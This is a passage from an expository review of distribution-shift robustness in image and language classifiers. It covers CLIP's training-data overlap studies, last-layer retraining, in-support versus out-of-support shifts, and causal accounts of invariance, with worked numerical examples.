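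A different property did separate the groups. In most of the robust CLIP networks, a few features had values far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is the average of

((h(i) − μ) / σ)⁴

over all features i of a picture, where h(i) is the value of a feature and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that picture's features. Values that follow a normal distribution give about 3, and a few extreme values push the average far higher. The non-robust networks stayed near 3. So did the robust networks after fine-tuning on ImageNet, although they kept part of their robustness. Extreme features may therefore be a sign that a network is robust, but a network can be robust without them, and it isn't clear what they contribute.

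Counting a network's features doesn't show whether its classifier uses them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a way to check. They take a network that learned a spurious correlation in ordinary training, such as one between foliage and insects, and freeze everything except the last layer. They then retrain that layer on a small balanced set, in which insects and other objects appear equally often with and without foliage. After this, the classifier does much better on the groups it used to get wrong, such as insects on sand.

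The logic is the same as in the mug example. Let the old score be shape + 2 × foliage, where each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent. An insect on sand scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier rejects it. In the balanced set, foliage doesn't predict the label, so retraining the last layer brings foliage's weight close to zero. The insect's score becomes about +1, and the classifier accepts it. This works only if the frozen part of the network already has a shape feature. Without one, an insect on sand and a stone on sand would give the last layer the same input, and no choice of weights could separate them. If accuracy on the neglected groups recovers, that is good evidence that ordinary training had already produced the useful features and that the last layer was relying on the wrong ones.

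Researchers dispute how much robustness last-layer retraining recovers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-served group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also requires someone to know which correlation is spurious and to collect examples that break it. Later work, such as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), aims to avoid the need for group labels.

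The experiments count against the idea that rich features are the common factor. Two classifiers can share every feature and still differ in robustness because their last layers weight the features differently. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for foliage lowers the weight on foliage, but there is no reason to expect it to lower the weight on lighting or on a hospital's scanner. Rich features make many invariances possible, but each one still depends on the data used to train the last layer.

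### Does the varied data already contain the test?

The main objection to this explanation is that a web collection of hundreds of millions of pictures already includes sketches, paintings, odd angles and cluttered rooms, so a network trained on it may do well on sketches because it has seen sketches. If so, the collection's "diversity" would just mean the shifts it happens to cover.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether CLIP's training data, LAION, contained the test pictures or close relatives of them. About 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04 percent had one in the ImageNet training set. CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the sketches that resembled nothing in LAION and up to 69 percent of those with near-duplicates there.

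They then removed the close relatives and retrained. They started with a version of LAION with 200 million pictures and no duplicates, plus ImageNet itself. They measured similarity by comparing the pictures' features in an existing CLIP network. For each test picture, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest picture in ImageNet's training set. After this, the new CLIP model's training data was only as close to the test set as ImageNet's training set is. The table gives accuracy in percent.

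| Pictures removed | Number | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

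Removing the closest pictures lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, but accuracy was still far above the roughly 14 percent that the trend for ImageNet models predicts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness and that the rest must come from other properties of the data.

Removing the training pictures closest to the sketches lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R about as much as removing those closest to ImageNet-R did. Neither removal had much effect on accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Each row of the table is a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little, but the drops on sketches and renditions are larger than that. Losing an invariance that sketches and renditions share would produce this pattern.

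The researchers acknowledged that their deletions were incomplete. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs, so the network could still learn what sketches look like in general. Removing every sketch would have required a reliable way to recognize one, which they did not have.

A year later, several of the same researchers built one. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labeled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Renditions were pictures with flat or simplified textures, mostly sketches, paintings and graphics. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they found at least 11 million renditions still in the most heavily pruned dataset of 2023. They then collected 57 million pictures that were almost certainly natural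 and 16 million that were almost certainly renditions.

The next experiment compared CLIP models trained on 57 million pictures each, with different shares of renditions. The researchers averaged accuracy over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets, after removing renditions from the natural sets and natural pictures from the rendition sets.

| Training set of 57 million | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
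|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP got fewer than half as many renditions right. The drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that more natural pictures would not make up for it, although nobody has tested this at the scale of the largest CLIP models. The strict selection of natural pictures also discarded everything ambiguous, such as collages and photographs with large graphics, so the natural set differs from random LAION pictures in more than its lack of renditions. The second and third rows avoid this problem because they differ from the first only in the pictures that were swapped. The swap more than doubled accuracy on renditions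 and changed accuracy on photographs by about a point.

The two results fit together, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present theirs as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. Deleting near-copies did little harm because CLIP could still learn to recognize a sketch of a dog from sketches of cats and chairs, whereas deleting the whole style removed those sketches too and did great harm. CLIP therefore seems to learn an invariance to a style that carries over from one kind of object to another, but it learns this mainly from pictures in that style.

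The results for effective robustness were similar. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on natural pictures were as robust as models trained on random LAION pictures. On sketches and renditions, they lost most of their advantage and came close to models trained on ImageNet. Changing the training data can therefore reduce CLIP's robustness to drawings without reducing its robustness to new photographs, even though both are high in the ordinary version of CLIP and would correlate in a table that compared it with older models. Nobody in this line of work has removed all the odd camera angles or all the cluttered rooms from LAION, so CLIP's robustness to new photographs could still come from particular kinds of picture too. Removing them would be difficult, because "odd angle" is much harder to define than "drawing".

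Another experiment, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, suggests that the separation is not complete. They added renditions in steps to sets of natural photographs of different sizes. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings, though adding a few renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. A network apparently learns most of what a mug looks like from photographs, but needs some drawings, of mugs or of other things, to recognize one without its usual texture.

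## What pretraining does not fix: new inputs and broken correlations

Pretraining greatly improves some robustness scores, such as those on sketches, but barely improves others, such as those on ImageNet-V2. One explanation, which falls between the two main ones, is that models fail under distribution shift in a few distinct ways and pretraining repairs only some of them. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry focus on two of these failures. A model may meet inputs unlike anything in its training data, or it may rely on a correlation that the shift breaks. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with new inputs but not with broken correlations.

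### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 90 percent of the cats are indoors and 90 percent of the dogs are outdoors. It will probably learn to treat a sofa as evidence of a cat. If it is later used on photographs where the pattern is reversed, it will make many mistakes, even though its training data included cats on lawns and dogs on sofas. This is an in-support shift, meaning that any input that appears after the shift could reasonably have appeared in training.

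Suppose that all the training photographs were taken in daylight and people use the classifier at night. The training data could not have contained anything like a night photograph, so the shift is out-of-support.

The word "reasonably" matters here because no two photographs are identical, so a literal reading would make almost every new picture out-of-support. A geometric definition has a similar problem. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that when inputs have many dimensions, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, the region covered by all weighted averages of the training points. Sorting shifts into the two kinds therefore requires judging which differences count.

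### Why fine-tuning keeps only part of the starting point

Cohen-Wang and colleagues support their rule with a theorem about logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With inputs x, weights w and a label y that is +1 or −1, the probability of a positive label is

P(y = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Training starts from some initial weights, which may be random or come from pretraining. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss

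L(w) = sum over training examples of ln(1 + e^(−y × w·x))

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, a flat slice through the origin with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so that some features never vary in training. The other is that the loss has a minimum. This rules out training data that some choice of weights classifies perfectly, since larger weights would then lower the loss forever. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges to

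final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W)

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

This happens because each example pushes the weights in the direction of its own inputs, so every step stays inside W and the part of the weights perpendicular to W never changes. Within W, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches wherever it starts.

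Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let the first input be 1 for an indoor photograph and −1 for an outdoor one. Let the second measure how brightly the animal's eyes reflect a camera flash, and let it be 0 in every training photograph because they were all taken by day. A positive label means "cat". Three quarters of the indoor photographs show cats and three quarters of the outdoor ones show dogs. For every four photographs, the loss is

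3 × ln(1 + e^(−w₁)) + ln(1 + e^(w₁))

and its slope is (e^(w₁) − 3) / (1 + e^(w₁)), which is zero when e^(w₁) = 3. The first weight therefore converges to ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever its initial value. The second weight is always multiplied by 0 in training, so it has no effect on the loss and keeps its initial value.

Suppose model P starts at (0, 2) and model Q at (5, −2). After training, P is at (1.10, 2) and Q at (1.10, −2). The table gives the probability of "cat" under each model.

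| Photograph | Inputs | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, day | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Outdoors, day | (−1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Indoors, night, bright eyes | (1, 1) | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Outdoors, night, bright eyes | (−1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The models agree on every photograph like those in training and disagree on night photographs. If bright eyes are a sign of a cat, P will do better at night, and its advantage comes entirely from its initial weights. Pretraining on a collection that included night photographs could have supplied those weights. But if, after training, only a quarter of indoor daytime photographs show cats, both models will still answer "cat" for all of them and be right on only a quarter. No initial value of the first weight would have helped, because training replaced it.

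The theorem is narrower than the rule of thumb. It depends on the subspace W, not on the support of the training data. If the first input took the value 5 after a shift, that value would be new, but the training data would still determine both models' predictions for it. The theorem also applies to logistic regression, where the inputs are fixed, whereas fine-tuning a neural network changes its features.

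The theorem also assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling. A model that starts with a first weight of 0 and stops training early would rely less on the setting than a fully trained one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned CLIP with a low learning rate or for only a few epochs. The model kept substantial effective robustness even under an in-support shift, but its accuracy was generally lower both before and after the shift, so they considered these hyperparameters unreasonable in practice. For their main experiments, they chose the hyperparameters with the highest in-distribution accuracy, as someone without shifted data would have to do.

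### Four constructed shifts

To test the rule on neural networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues modified ImageNet to create two shifts of each kind. Their tints mix one part color with three parts original image across the whole picture.

| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a color tied to their class, half a random color | All have a random color | In-support |
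| Label frequencies | Half of the classes are four times as common as the rest | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random color | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, CLIP and AugReg, and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. To save computing, they drew the accuracy trend through snapshots of the network trained from scratch at different stages of training, instead of through many models. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to unseen tints and flips, but close to none on the two in-support shifts.

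The two tint shifts make the best comparison because their test pictures are tinted in the same way and only their training pictures differ. Pretraining helped in one case but not the other. The likely reason is that a pretrained network starts out fairly insensitive to tint and stays that way when fine-tuned on untinted pictures, but learns to use tint when fine-tuned on pictures whose tint predicts the class. So a network can lose an invariance it gained in pretraining, and its robustness to tinted pictures depends on what it learns afterwards.

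The rule weakened when the spurious correlation became very strong. When 90 percent of training pictures were tinted with the color of their class, pretrained networks gained some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is close to out-of-support, since only one training picture in ten has a random tint, and that pretrained networks may learn more from those few. They interpret in the same way an earlier finding that pretraining helped language models with spurious correlations because the models generalized better from the few training examples that broke the pattern. So the two kinds of shift differ by degree, and pretraining can help somewhat near the boundary between them.

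### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures in natural test sets

Natural shifts usually mix the two kinds. Some sketches look almost like photographs, for example, and most do not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore divided three test sets, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, into pictures that look as if they could have come from ImageNet and pictures that don't. They trained a classifier to tell each test set from ImageNet and used its answers to estimate how much more likely a picture x is under ImageNet than under the test set:

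ratio = P(ImageNet | x) / P(test set | x) × (number of test-set pictures) / (number of ImageNet pictures)

A picture with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. For instance, suppose the classifier was trained on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and about 50,000 sketches, and it gives a sketch a 20 percent chance of coming from ImageNet. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the sketch is out-of-support.

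The 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support parts of ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than on the in-support parts. The out-of-support pictures might be harder and leave more room for improvement, so the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support ones, measured by how many of the models trained from scratch got each picture wrong. The gap in effective robustness narrowed but remained large.

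The in-support parts are small, with 162 pictures for ImageNet-Sketch and 588 for ImageNet-R. An accuracy of 70 percent on 162 pictures has a standard error of 3.6 points, and averaging over 55 models does not remove this error. The large gains on unfamiliar pictures are well established, but the evidence for almost no gain on familiar sketches is weaker.

ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The method classified 8,080 of its 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pretrained models gained almost nothing on either those images or the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that the images still look much like ImageNet's, and that accuracy may fall on them because they are harder, not because they are new. That is plausible, and the rule is only that pretraining can help with new inputs. But this result also means that the method's out-of-support label does not predict when pretraining will help.

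### Fixing the two failures separately

If new inputs and broken correlations are different problems, a remedy for one should not fix the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, training on pictures from 2002 to 2012 and testing on pictures from 2016 and 2017. They scored each model by its accuracy in the world region where it did worst, so a good model had to handle both later years and regions with few training pictures. They compared CLIP pretraining with last-layer retraining on balanced data, the method of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson.

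Pretraining and retraining each produced some effective robustness, and combining them produced the most. The pictures that pretraining corrected were mostly different from those that retraining corrected, and the combined model got most of both sets right. This is good evidence for two separate problems. The result was less clear in a second experiment, on small CIFAR-10 pictures with both a spurious tint and unfamiliar black borders. The corrected pictures overlapped more, and the combination gave the highest accuracy on the shifted data but not the highest effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that every test picture in that experiment posed both problems at once.

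Their hair-color experiment shows how the two problems interact. CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs in which 24 percent of the women but only 2 percent of the men are blond. A classifier trained to recognize blond hair can therefore use gender as a clue, and it tends to fail on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair color it classified worst.

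The researchers then built a training set of only 64 pictures, all of women. They took 32 photographs and used an image-editing program to make a copy of each with the opposite hair color. Only the hair color changed, so age, hairstyle and everything else were equally common among blond and non-blond examples. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on pictures of this kind were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples.

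Training on the small set, which had no men, helped the classifier with men because gender never varied there. Training therefore had no reason to use gender, much as the second input in the worked example kept its initial weight, whereas in the large set gender predicted the label and gained weight. Removing the men turned the problem from a broken correlation into a new input, which pretraining can handle, and CLIP generalized from women to men better than networks trained from scratch. As with last-layer retraining, someone first has to know which correlation is misleading.

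### Measuring the two kinds of shift

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry sorted shifts by whether their inputs were new. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, had earlier measured two similar quantities for any pair of datasets. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that appear in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift measures how much the link between features and labels changes for features that appear in both. In symbols, with p and q for the training and test distributions of a feature z,

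diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features found in both

where the sum runs over the labels y. Both measures range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

Suppose half of the training photographs are indoors and half outdoors, while the test photographs are 40 percent indoors, 40 percent outdoors and 20 percent in snow. Snow appears only in the test data, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose also that the chance of a cat is 75 percent indoors and 25 percent outdoors in training, and the reverse in the test. Both indoors and outdoors, the probability of each of the two labels differs by 0.5 between training and test, for a total of 1. The square root of each setting's training share times its test share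 is √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.447. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.447 + 0.447) = 0.447.

In practice, nobody has a list of features, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell the two datasets apart and used the features it learned. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style, among photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
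| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between handwritten digits and their color | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between hair color and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs to renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The first four rows are as expected, but the last two are harder to accept. Cohen-Wang and colleagues classify 98 percent of ImageNet-R and 81 percent of ImageNet-V2 as out-of-support, but the near-zero diversity shifts here suggest that almost nothing in them is new. Part of the disagreement comes from the methods' different thresholds for what counts as new. Ye and colleagues count a feature as new only if its estimated density in one dataset is practically zero, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a picture as new if it is more than five times as likely to come from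 the test set.

The estimates are also noisy. For Camelyon, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1. ImageNet-V2 has only 10 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, which is very few for estimating how features relate to labels, so some of its estimated correlation shift may be noise. The two kinds of shift are easy to tell apart in extreme cases, but researchers disagree about which kind is present in the ImageNet test sets used in most factor analyses.

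### Training methods under each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues also compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed to improve accuracy after a shift, using four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each dataset, a method got +1 if its accuracy was above the error range of ordinary training, −1 if it was below and 0 otherwise. They then added up each method's scores within each group of datasets.

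| Method | Diversity shift (four datasets) | Correlation shift (three datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

Three methods beat ordinary training under diversity shift and two under correlation shift, but none beat it under both. Across all 15 methods, the totals for the two kinds of shift correlate at about −0.1, so a method's success with one kind barely predicts its success with the other. If training methods could raise a common robustness factor, the correlation would have been positive.

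This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the differences are small and the scores reduce them to three values. On CelebA, no method scored above the error range of ordinary training. The largest gains came on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset, where a method called IRM reached 60.2 percent and ordinary training reached 29.9. IRM then did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and about the same on the third correlation dataset. It apparently learned to ignore color in digits without getting better at ignoring spurious correlations in general, which suggests that even robustness to broken correlations is not a single trait.

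The study also doesn't test pretraining, since most of its networks were pretrained on ImageNet before any method was applied. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry cite a study by Wiles and others that defined several types of shift. It found that pretraining often improved performance under them, while most other remedies helped only in specific settings. That result is closer to the common-factor explanation, but it is compatible with the rule of thumb if pretraining improved shifted accuracy and not effective robustness.

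### Newer models and models used without fine-tuning

The experiments on constructed shifts all involved fine-tuning the whole network on the task data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models are often more robust when used without fine-tuning (zero-shot) or with only the last layer retrained, although such models are usually less accurate in distribution. Averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version can even help against dataset biases, because the zero-shot model was not trained on the biased data.

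Pretraining can also introduce biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. The fine-tuned network was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the pictures, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. The pretrained network would be less robust on new pictures that contained tennis balls.

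CLIP shows a similar weakness on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water but only 70.1 percent of those on land. A related model trained on 12 million pictures was less sensitive to the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million.

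*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) suggests that scale helps zero-shot models with spurious correlations but isn't enough. Among 194 models from 16 families, those trained on more data tended to be more robust, with the correlation falling from 0.59 to 0.41 across the bias settings. At the same scale, carefully selected training data raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 25 percent over unfiltered data. This goes beyond the rule of thumb, because pretraining data affected robustness to spurious correlations. It does not contradict the experiments with fine-tuned networks, since a zero-shot model has no fine-tuning data from which to learn a new bias.

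*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models resist spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, and that larger CLIP models resist them better than smaller ones. But CLIP models did much worse than linear classifiers when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when a picture contained misleading text. Replacing a trained classifier with a text prompt seems to reduce one weakness and add others.

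Accuracy alone may not show which of these weaknesses caused an error. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that a drop in accuracy on an unusual background does not prove that CLIP relied on the background, and that high accuracy does not prove that it looked at the object. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) calls familiar tests such as Waterbirds and CelebA contrived, and proposes testing visual question-answering models on spurious correlations that arise outside such tasks.

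For models that do receive further training, newer evidence mostly agrees with the rule. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that starting from ImageNet weights improved overall performance without making bias worse, especially on small datasets such as Waterbirds. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) further trained pretrained language models on data in which either 10 or 90 percent of the examples carried a spurious correlation. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90 percent, depending on the task and the training method.

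However, better pretraining can go with better results on a test of spurious correlations. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that the newer language model DeBERTa-v3 had much higher worst-group accuracy than the older BERT on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison does not control for in-distribution accuracy, though.

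## Why each shift could need its own invariance

Pretraining helps with some shifts and barely with others, and a training method that handles one broken correlation can fail on another. The theory of causal models offers a reason, since it describes data as the product of separate mechanisms and a distribution shift as a change to one or more of them. Each mechanism that can change may therefore need its own invariance. The same theory contains a serious argument that robustness is one general trait, because a model that handles enough of these changes at once must have something general.

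### Shifts as changes of mechanism

A causal model lists the variables in a problem and gives each one a mechanism, a rule that produces its value from its direct causes and some random noise. In pictures from a wildlife camera, one mechanism determines which animals visit, another determines the light, and a third turns animal, light and lens into a picture. Causal models assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. For example, a scratched lens changes how the pictures look but not which animals pass by. The new pictures may resemble those in training or be unlike any of them, so a change in one mechanism can cause either an in-support or an out-of-support shift.

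A predictor uses a relation between its inputs and the target. It is stable under a shift if that relation does not pass through the changed mechanism. Suppose Y is the severity of an infection, X1 is the patient's exposure to the germ, and X2 and X3 are readings from two blood tests that run on different machines:

Y = X1 + noise

X2 = Y + noise

X3 = Y + noise

Each input differs from Y by independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from X1, with or without the tests, is the plain average of the inputs used. With k inputs, its mean squared error is 1/k.

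Shift A is a fault that adds 2 to every reading of X2, and shift B is the same fault in X3. A fault in one of the k inputs moves the average by 2/k, which adds (2/k)² to the error.

| Inputs used | No shift | Shift A | Shift B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 and X3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

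Of the four predictors, one is stable under neither shift, one only under A, one only under B and one under both. We therefore can't infer from a predictor's stability under A whether it is stable under B. If we score the predictors by how much their error rises, robustness to A and robustness to B are negatively correlated, at about −0.48. This is because dropping X2 raises the weight on X3 from a third to a half, so a fault in X3 adds 1 to the error instead of 0.44.

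The predictor that uses X1 alone is stable under both shifts, but its error is three times that of the full predictor when nothing shifts. It beats the full predictor only if one machine has a fault larger than about 2.45, or if both machines have faults larger than about 1.22.

If everyone's exposure rises by 2, Y and both tests rise with it, and none of the four predictors gets worse. The error of a predictor that used only the two tests would rise from 0.40 to 0.56, so leaving out an input can also create an instability. If instead the germ becomes more dangerous and adds 2 to Y itself, X1 alone, which is the most stable predictor under faulty machines, becomes the least stable. Its error rises to 5, while the full predictor's error rises only to 0.78 because the tests rise with Y.

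### Five definitions of invariance

In this example, the equations show which inputs to drop. Nobody has the equations for photographs or text, so researchers train networks to find features that are invariant, in some sense, across several sources of training data, called domains. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) divides these methods into five families.

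| Family | What the features must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Data augmentation | They are the same for an input and its altered copies, such as a rotated picture |
| Marginal distribution | They have the same distribution in every domain |
| Conditional distribution | They have the same distribution in every domain among examples with the same label |
| Sufficiency | Given the features, the label has the same probabilities in every domain |
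| Shared best predictor | One predictor built on the features is the best possible in every domain |

These requirements can conflict. Suppose 10 percent of patients at one clinic have a disease and 30 percent at another. A feature that detected the disease perfectly would be positive at those same rates, so it would violate the marginal requirement but meet the conditional one. A feature that flags 90 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones at both clinics also meets the conditional requirement. But a positive result means a 50 percent chance of disease at the first clinic and 79 percent at the second, so this feature fails the sufficiency requirement.

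To find out which requirement is right for a given problem, Wang and Veitch defined the spurious factors that a model should be invariant to. These are causes of the input that vary with the label but do not cause it. In their example, a program screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting affects the photographs and does not cause the disease, but staff might leave the lights on more often for patients who see badly. A hidden common cause links the spurious factor and the label, and the distribution of that cause differs between domains. Wang and Veitch proved that such shifts can arise from only three families of causal structure, and that each implies a different invariance.

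| Causal structure | Example | Invariance it implies | Does an invariant predictor stay accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Eye disease and a retinal photograph | Conditional distribution | Mostly, if label frequencies change little |
| A hidden cause links the label to a spurious factor in the input | Whether readers find a review helpful, when the writer's cheerfulness affects the text | Marginal distribution | No guarantee |
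| The input includes both causes and effects of the label | A disease and a large set of medical tests | Sufficiency | Yes |

Requiring all domains to share the same best predictor is a weaker form of sufficiency and suits the third structure. It works for the first structure only after reweighting the data so that each label is equally common in every domain. Enforcing the wrong invariance can be worse than enforcing none, because it may make a model rely more on the spurious factor.

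The last column of the table matters because people often treat invariance and robustness as the same thing. When the label causes the input, a classifier's error in a new domain is its old error rate on each label, weighted by how common that label is in the new domain. Suppose a classifier misses 20 percent of sick patients and misjudges 5 percent of healthy ones. If the share of sick patients doubles from 10 to 20 percent, its overall error rises from 6.5 to 8 percent. In the review example, nothing limits how much the error can grow, because the relation between text and helpfulness may differ between books and electronics even after a model has learned to ignore the writer's mood.

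Data augmentation is an exception. Training a network to produce identical features for all altered copies of an input gives the right invariance whatever the causal structure, provided the copies cover every value of the spurious factors and change nothing else. Real alterations seldom meet this condition. Changing a bird's color may change which species the image shows, and networks sometimes memorize the particular alterations used in training. Each alteration also targets particular factors, so brightening retinal photographs may help with differences in lighting but does nothing about camera wear.

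Wang and Veitch group all spurious factors into one unobserved variable, so a feature that fully met their definition of invariance would ignore lighting, cameras and eye drops together. But the training methods other than augmentation enforce only a weaker condition on the available domains. If the clinics differed only in lighting, a feature that depended on eye drops could still satisfy that condition.

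The evidence for this theory is mostly mathematical. Wang and Veitch point to an earlier comparison in which methods that matched distributions within each label consistently beat methods that matched them overall, and note that in its benchmarks the label causes the input. They explained these results after the fact, which supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. They also leave open how often real shifts have the structure their theorems assume.

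### Removing one relation and keeping the rest

Dropping an input discards all its information, including any that would have stayed reliable. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) examined how precisely a predictor can avoid a changed mechanism in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. They draw a causal model as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the arrows that may change as unstable.

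One of their examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the model was meant for deciding whom to admit, before any patient had received intensive care. The causal arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because each hospital has its own admission policy. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, a model that used this along with asthma and pneumonia would have been stable when the policy changed.

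In general, a prediction is stable if no unstable arrow lies on an open path between the inputs and the target, and the target's mechanism does not change. An open path is a chain of arrows that makes two variables informative about each other, given what the predictor already uses. Subbaswamy and colleagues sort predictors into three levels by how finely they can close unstable paths.

A variation on the infection example shows the differences. Severity Y has a variance of 1. Doctors choose a dose, and the dose and the disease both raise a laboratory result:

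dose = s × Y + noise

result = Y + dose + noise

The strength s is 1 at the training hospital and different elsewhere, so the arrow from severity to dose is unstable. At the lowest level, a predictor can only use or ignore each input. Both the dose and the result depend on the unstable arrow, so the only stable predictor ignores them and always predicts the average severity, with an error of 1. At the next level, a predictor estimates severity as if someone had set the dose without looking at the patient, which removes every arrow into the dose. Here that means subtracting the dose from the result, which leaves severity plus noise. The best prediction is half of that difference, and its error is 0.5 at every hospital.

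The highest level uses counterfactuals, the values a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different. Counterfactuals can remove a single arrow into a variable and keep the others. This would help if another, stable arrow into the dose also carried information about severity, because the intermediate level would discard that information too.

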